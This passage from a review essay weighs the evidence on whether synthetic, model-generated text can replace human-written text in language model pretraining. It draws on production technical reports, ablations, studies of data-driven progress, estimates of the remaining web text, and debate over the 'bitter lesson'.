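The system started with 274 specifications derived from human-written problems and never trained on human-written solutions. On a separate set of basic programming problems, it solved 25.3% on the first attempt, compared with 11.0% for a model trained in the same way without new problems. On a second set, the scores were 16.2% and 11.0%. Both models had the same verifier, so the difference comes from the extra problems.

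The system did begin from a model pretrained on human text, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. The same is true of *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a model invents coding tasks and a program runs the code to check its answers. The "zero data" in that paper's title means that this later stage uses no human-curated problems, not that pretraining used no human data. Starting from random weights, as Cowsik and colleagues did, would be much harder here. A checker can only select from what the solver produces, and an untrained network would almost never write a valid Rust program, so there would be almost nothing to keep.

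Correctness also isn't enough to keep the problems useful. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that asks only for sorted output. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) addresses a similar failure in mathematics, where models that propose theorems tend to drift towards needlessly complicated, unimportant ones. Chen and Li counter this by favouring variety among the proposed theorems.

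*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that collapse can affect the solver as well. Its system trains on theorems that the proof checker Lean can verify. If the solver's attempts become too alike, the part of the system that proposes problems no longer gets a useful training signal. The researchers prevented this by changing the solver's training objective. They also based new problems on theorems the solver hadn't yet proved from a fixed target list, and added a third role for the model, a guide that rates the quality of each proposed problem.

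## What production models and progress accounts show about human data

Most controlled experiments on generated text use small models. Technical reports on production models describe training on trillions of tokens, and several now state how many of those tokens another model generated. These reports include few controlled comparisons, so they are better evidence of which data developers think is worth paying for than of why that data works.

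### Generated text in production corpora

Nemotron-CC is an English corpus that the chip company NVIDIA built from Common Crawl, and several developers of open models have trained on it. According to NVIDIA, 1.9 trillion of the corpus's 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. *KORMo* (2025) describes a Korean-English model that used 1 trillion of those synthetic tokens, which Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct wrote by rephrasing good web pages. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the company Arcee. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), about 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web pages, 1 trillion were multilingual text and 0.8 trillion were code.

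| Corpus | Total tokens | Model-written tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 30% |
| KORMo | 3.5 trillion | At least 1 trillion | At least 29% |
| Trinity Large | 20 trillion | Just over 8 trillion | About 40% |

The last figure assumes that all of DatologyAI's text went into the mixture once. Arcee then trained the model on 17 trillion tokens sampled from that mixture.

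*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives an even larger amount, about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Nearly 17% of the corpus is solutions to problems with the reasoning written out. The developers leave most of the synthetic text unchecked. They don't compare mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code, because strict checks would throw away too much text and make the rest less varied. Instead they measure variety by compressing the text, since repetitive text compresses better, and their final data compresses about as well as natural web text and code. This is a weak safeguard because random errors also make text harder to compress. Unchecked answers also produced a worse model in the eigenvalue experiment of Feng and colleagues, which is another reason for caution, although a long solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many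 correct steps.

Developers also reuse each other's synthetic text. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, which mixes web pages with generated data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model that takes most of its web data from Nemotron-CC. Its developers repeated the best pages and the synthetic text several times instead of using the large pools of medium-quality pages.

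This reuse could spread patterns in the output of a few rephrasing models to many other models. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA did all its rephrasing with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The company had previously rephrased only the top-rated pages. It gained another 2.1 trillion tokens by applying five prompts to pages from the next tier down in 110 snapshots of Common Crawl. NVIDIA also translated pages into English, and found only after training had begun that its quality classifiers were giving high scores to some uninformative translations, such as advertisements.

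Some generated text depends more heavily on what the generator learned in training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SKT, describes a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens that includes two kinds of synthetic data, one generated from existing documents and the other from topics alone. Stronger open models helped write the synthetic text.

Much less information is public about closed models. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer followed in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which remarks that labs rarely share this kind of data. But a loss curve doesn't show what the model trained on, so the shares in the table may not hold for the most capable models.

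### Published ablations

An ablation is a comparison in which developers add or remove one ingredient and keep the rest of the recipe the same. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports one for synthetic questions and answers. NVIDIA generated them from the training portions of many public datasets, leaving out the test portions, and added them to 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining:

| Test | Without | With |
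|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Code, average | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Common sense | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 87.6 | 87.9 |

The GPQA gain is about six times the size of any other. GPQA questions have four options, so the original score of 30.8 was close to the 25 expected from guessing, even though the model did well on the other tests. The model may have already known much of the science and learned from the new data how to handle this type of question. The smaller gains are a better guide to how much it learned from the data in general.

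*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers a case where human text is scarce. To improve its models in twelve Indian languages, NVIDIA translated English web documents, kept the translations that passed a quality check, and mixed them with natural text in those languages. A 10% share of this mixture brought substantial gains, and larger shares brought further but diminishing gains. The comparison varied the natural and translated text together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from translation.

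The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) compared synthetic text with web text more directly. Microsoft fixed the amount of unique synthetic text, trained one model on 4 passes through it and another on 12, and filled the rest of each training run with fresh web pages. The model with 12 passes did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Extra passes through the synthetic text therefore helped more than fresh web pages did, at least on this exam, which is more like textbook exercises than like the web.

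The *K2-Horizon* developers found that mathematics and instruction-style data help small models quickly and then stop helping, while web text becomes more valuable as models grow. If that holds generally, experiments on small models exaggerate how much web text a developer can do without.

### Progress from data and progress from models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much improvements in data have contributed to progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public corpus, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models using combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 corpus, with up to 10^19 operations each.

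They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Comparing them by loss would have been unfair, because each corpus prepares a model for a different kind of text. They express improvements in terms of compute, so a gain of 12 means that a model would need 12 times as much compute with the old data to reach the same score.

At 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a gain of a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave a factor of 3.7. Together these multiply to about 44, with data accounting for about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. The two gains also seem largely independent, since the sum of a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores.

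The experiment mainly measures text quality. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations would train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the smallest corpus, has about 9 billion, so even the 2019 data would have been enough for that run without repetition. Later corpora are much larger, which matters a lot for production models but probably contributed little to the 12.0.

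The tests could also inflate the figure. Patel and Han note that developers of recent corpora train classifiers to pick out text that improves model performance. If those developers measure performance on benchmarks similar to those in OLMES, part of the gain is a better match between the corpus and the test.

Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for large models. Poor text harms a small model more because it has little spare capacity, while a large model can train on a lot of it with little harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. They add that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment at a fixed small budget can't measure.

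### How much of the data gain is synthetic

UltraFineWeb probably contains almost no machine-generated text. The data table in *KORMo* marks it as non-synthetic and lists the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC separately. The crawl behind UltraFineWeb must include some pages that models wrote, but its developers added none deliberately. The improvement between 2019 and 2025 came from collecting more of the web and choosing better pages from it.

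Computation still helped improve the corpus, because a trained classifier selected the text, though it wrote none of it. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do this kind of work by testing one selection after another.

The Nemotron-CC corpus combines the two approaches. Su (2025) reports that models trained on it match those trained on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, on MMLU, and that it contains four times as many unique tokens of real text. NVIDIA kept more real text partly by switching off rule-based filters for pages that its classifiers rated highly. An 8-billion-parameter model that took about half of its 15 trillion training tokens from Nemotron-CC scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Llama 3.1 8B, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gain to either the rephrasing or the recovered text.

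Patel and Han didn't test whether synthetic text can extend a corpus without harming the model. They consider this question crucial because selection can improve a fixed body of text only up to a point.

### How much text is left

Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, counts the training data that is openly available. The Marin project gathered 152 open datasets totaling 25.25 trillion tokens, or about 23.1 trillion after it removed duplicates and benchmark answers. Held estimates that recent open-weight models were trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, so some already use more than the whole collection. The amount of human data is smaller still, because the collection includes datasets from NVIDIA and records of AI agents at work.

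When the text runs out depends on how developers train as well as on how much text there is. Training takes about 6ND operations. With 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, and the compute that D tokens can support is

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

For 23.1 trillion tokens, this comes to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If four passes over the text are almost as good as new text, as earlier work found, the limit rises 16-fold to about 2.6 × 10^27. But Patel and Han say that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as under the rule, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At the same compute, raising that ratio a hundredfold requires ten times as much text, so a developer who trains this way will run short long before one who builds larger models.

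The square in the formula also makes any new text more valuable than it looks, because doubling the text supports four times the compute.

### More text from the same crawl

Crawlers save a web page as code, with menus, scripts and advertisements around the main text. A program called an extractor picks out the text, and then filters discard pages that seem low-quality. Both steps lose a lot of human writing.

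*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three extractors on the same crawl. Combining their output increased the yield of the DCLM pipeline by up to 71% with no loss in benchmark scores. By the formula above, 71% more text supports about 2.9 times as much compute. The choice of extractor also changed scores by up to 10 points on questions about tables and 3 points on a programming test.

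The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus that starts from 245 billion raw web pages. Common filters at their usual settings would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its web data on science, code and mathematics. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the final corpus, and much of the text is high quality. The developers wrote separate filters for each field instead.

A language model can also do the extraction. The system in *ReScraper* (2026) reads a page as numbered lines and predicts which lines to keep and which words to delete. An ordinary program then makes the edits, so the remaining words are still the page author's. The extracted text is usually shorter than a standard extractor's, with a median of 75% of the length on the same page, so any increase in total yield has to come from keeping more pages. The system keeps short pages if their content is good,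 whereas rule-based filters often drop them just for being short.

PDFs are another large source. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* recovered more than 3 trillion tokens from them in over 1,000 languages. Common Crawl has lost much of this text because it cuts off large files. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) examined 7.9 million PDFs that exist in both cut and complete versions. The size limit affected 23% of the files but 63% of the text, because long documents hold most of the words. Two common parsers recovered only 1.4% and 11.4% of the affected text. Common Crawl raised the limit in March 2025, but files containing 30% of the text would still exceed it.

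These figures come from different collections, so they can't be multiplied together to estimate a total for the whole web. Still, today's corpora clearly contain much less text than people have put online. For now, developers can often choose between recovering human text and generating a substitute.

### Whether base models are still improving

The loss of OpenAI's new base models (models that have been through pretraining only) has fallen faster since early 2026. If a shortage of text were holding back pretraining, the loss should level off instead. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's 13 models since GPT-3.5, using the loss OpenAI measured for each on held-out code from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In perplexity, the annual improvement rose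 from about 2% to 14%.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning writer Raschka takes this as confirmation that pretraining still works.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would explain the timing of the sudden acceleration without a breakthrough in synthetic data.

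The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss per token. The test set is small. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve could be an artefact. But Kaplan's curve for Anthropic also falls over time, which makes it less likely that the whole trend is an error.

Even if the trend is real, it is weak evidence about human text, because the test consists of code. Code has a more regular structure than prose, and models can generate it in large amounts. A model could get much better at code without learning any more about history or everyday life.

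Pretraining also accounts for only part of the progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight models whose base models had the same perplexity. These models' scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35–75%). Roughly half of recent progress in open models may therefore come from later training and from more computation when the models are used.

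### Must facts and usage come from people?

The computational linguist Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that language models depend on human knowledge. The "bitter lesson" is Richard Sutton's claim that methods which exploit computation eventually beat methods which build in human knowledge. His examples include chess and Go. Rogers replies that the rules of a game supply the information, while a language model has to represent what people know and how they write. She says synthetic data can teach a model the form of a summary or an answer but can't supply the facts or the linguistic patterns.

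The evidence supports her on facts about the world. Models trained on SYNTH matched a web-trained model on subjects covered in their source articles but did far worse on others. Production pipelines also rely on source text, since most of the text generated for Trinity Large and Nemotron-CC rewrites existing pages. However, facts don't have to come from people, because sensors, laboratory instruments and program logs also record things that nobody could work out in advance.

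Her division between form and content is too strict in other areas. The Rust system of Wilf and colleagues produced correct programs that no person had written, and a proof checker can confirm a new theorem. Both the programs and the theorem are content that follows from rules the system already has. Rewording can also do more than teach a format. With the invented biographies, it made stored facts available to answer questions.

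Linguistic usage is harder to judge. NVIDIA's Indian-language data relies on a translation model that learned natural Hindi or Tamil usage from people. Translation can spread existing usage to new subjects, but it can't supply words that speakers have only just adopted. Comparing idioms and recent slang in translated and natural text would show how much this matters.

### Less value per token, but more tokens

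A middle position is that synthetic text is worth less per token than human text but lets developers keep scaling once human text runs out. If a developer has 20 trillion human tokens and generates 60 trillion synthetic ones, each worth a third as much, the total is equivalent to 40 trillion human tokens. That would support four times as much compute as the human tokens alone.

The alternative in that situation is to repeat human text, so synthetic text can be useful without matching new human text. In one of their tests, Yu and Xiong gave a 400-million-parameter model only 0.4 billion tokens of human text and repeated them until the model stopped improving, after about 14 passes. Those 5.5 billion training tokens helped the model as much as 2.9 billion new ones would have, so a repeated token was about half as useful as a new one on average. By the end, another pass added almost nothing,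 so synthetic text would have to add only slightly more to be the better choice.

This part of the position fits the evidence well, including the gains that SynPro and synthetic bootstrapped pretraining showed over repeating data. The claim that synthetic text is worth less per token doesn't hold in general. In the phi-4 comparison, training on repeated synthetic text gave higher MMLU scores than training on fresh web text, and Kang and colleagues found that a moderate share of rephrased text made training several times faster. Synthetic tokens tend to be worth less when they make up the whole corpus, or when the test covers many kinds of ordinary prose.

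### Can compute replace most of the corpus?

The Pleias researchers and their colleagues make the strongest case that it can. *It's All Training* concludes that pretraining on web text requires a second stage of training, but synthetic pretraining doesn't.

The SYNTH experiments support the claim that synthetic text can combine two stages into one. They don't show that human text has become unnecessary, because the models that generated SYNTH had learned from it.

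*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* reports that documents rephrased by Llama 1B Instruct were of no real use for training. The researchers therefore couldn't rely on their own models, which had trained from scratch on only 200 million tokens, and had to use a larger outside generator. Niklaus and colleagues did get good data from generators about the size of Llama 1B, so there is no fixed minimum size. But a generator does need considerable skill with language, which so far has come from human text.

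Compute can replace some training text without an outside generator. But even with the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, which was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text, a developer would still have to collect more than a quarter of the text otherwise needed.

Unlike Pleias, production developers still train on web text. Trinity Large, *K2-Horizon*, Motif 3 and A.X K2 all combine it with trillions of tokens from other sources, and *K2-Horizon* found that web text became more useful as its models grew larger.
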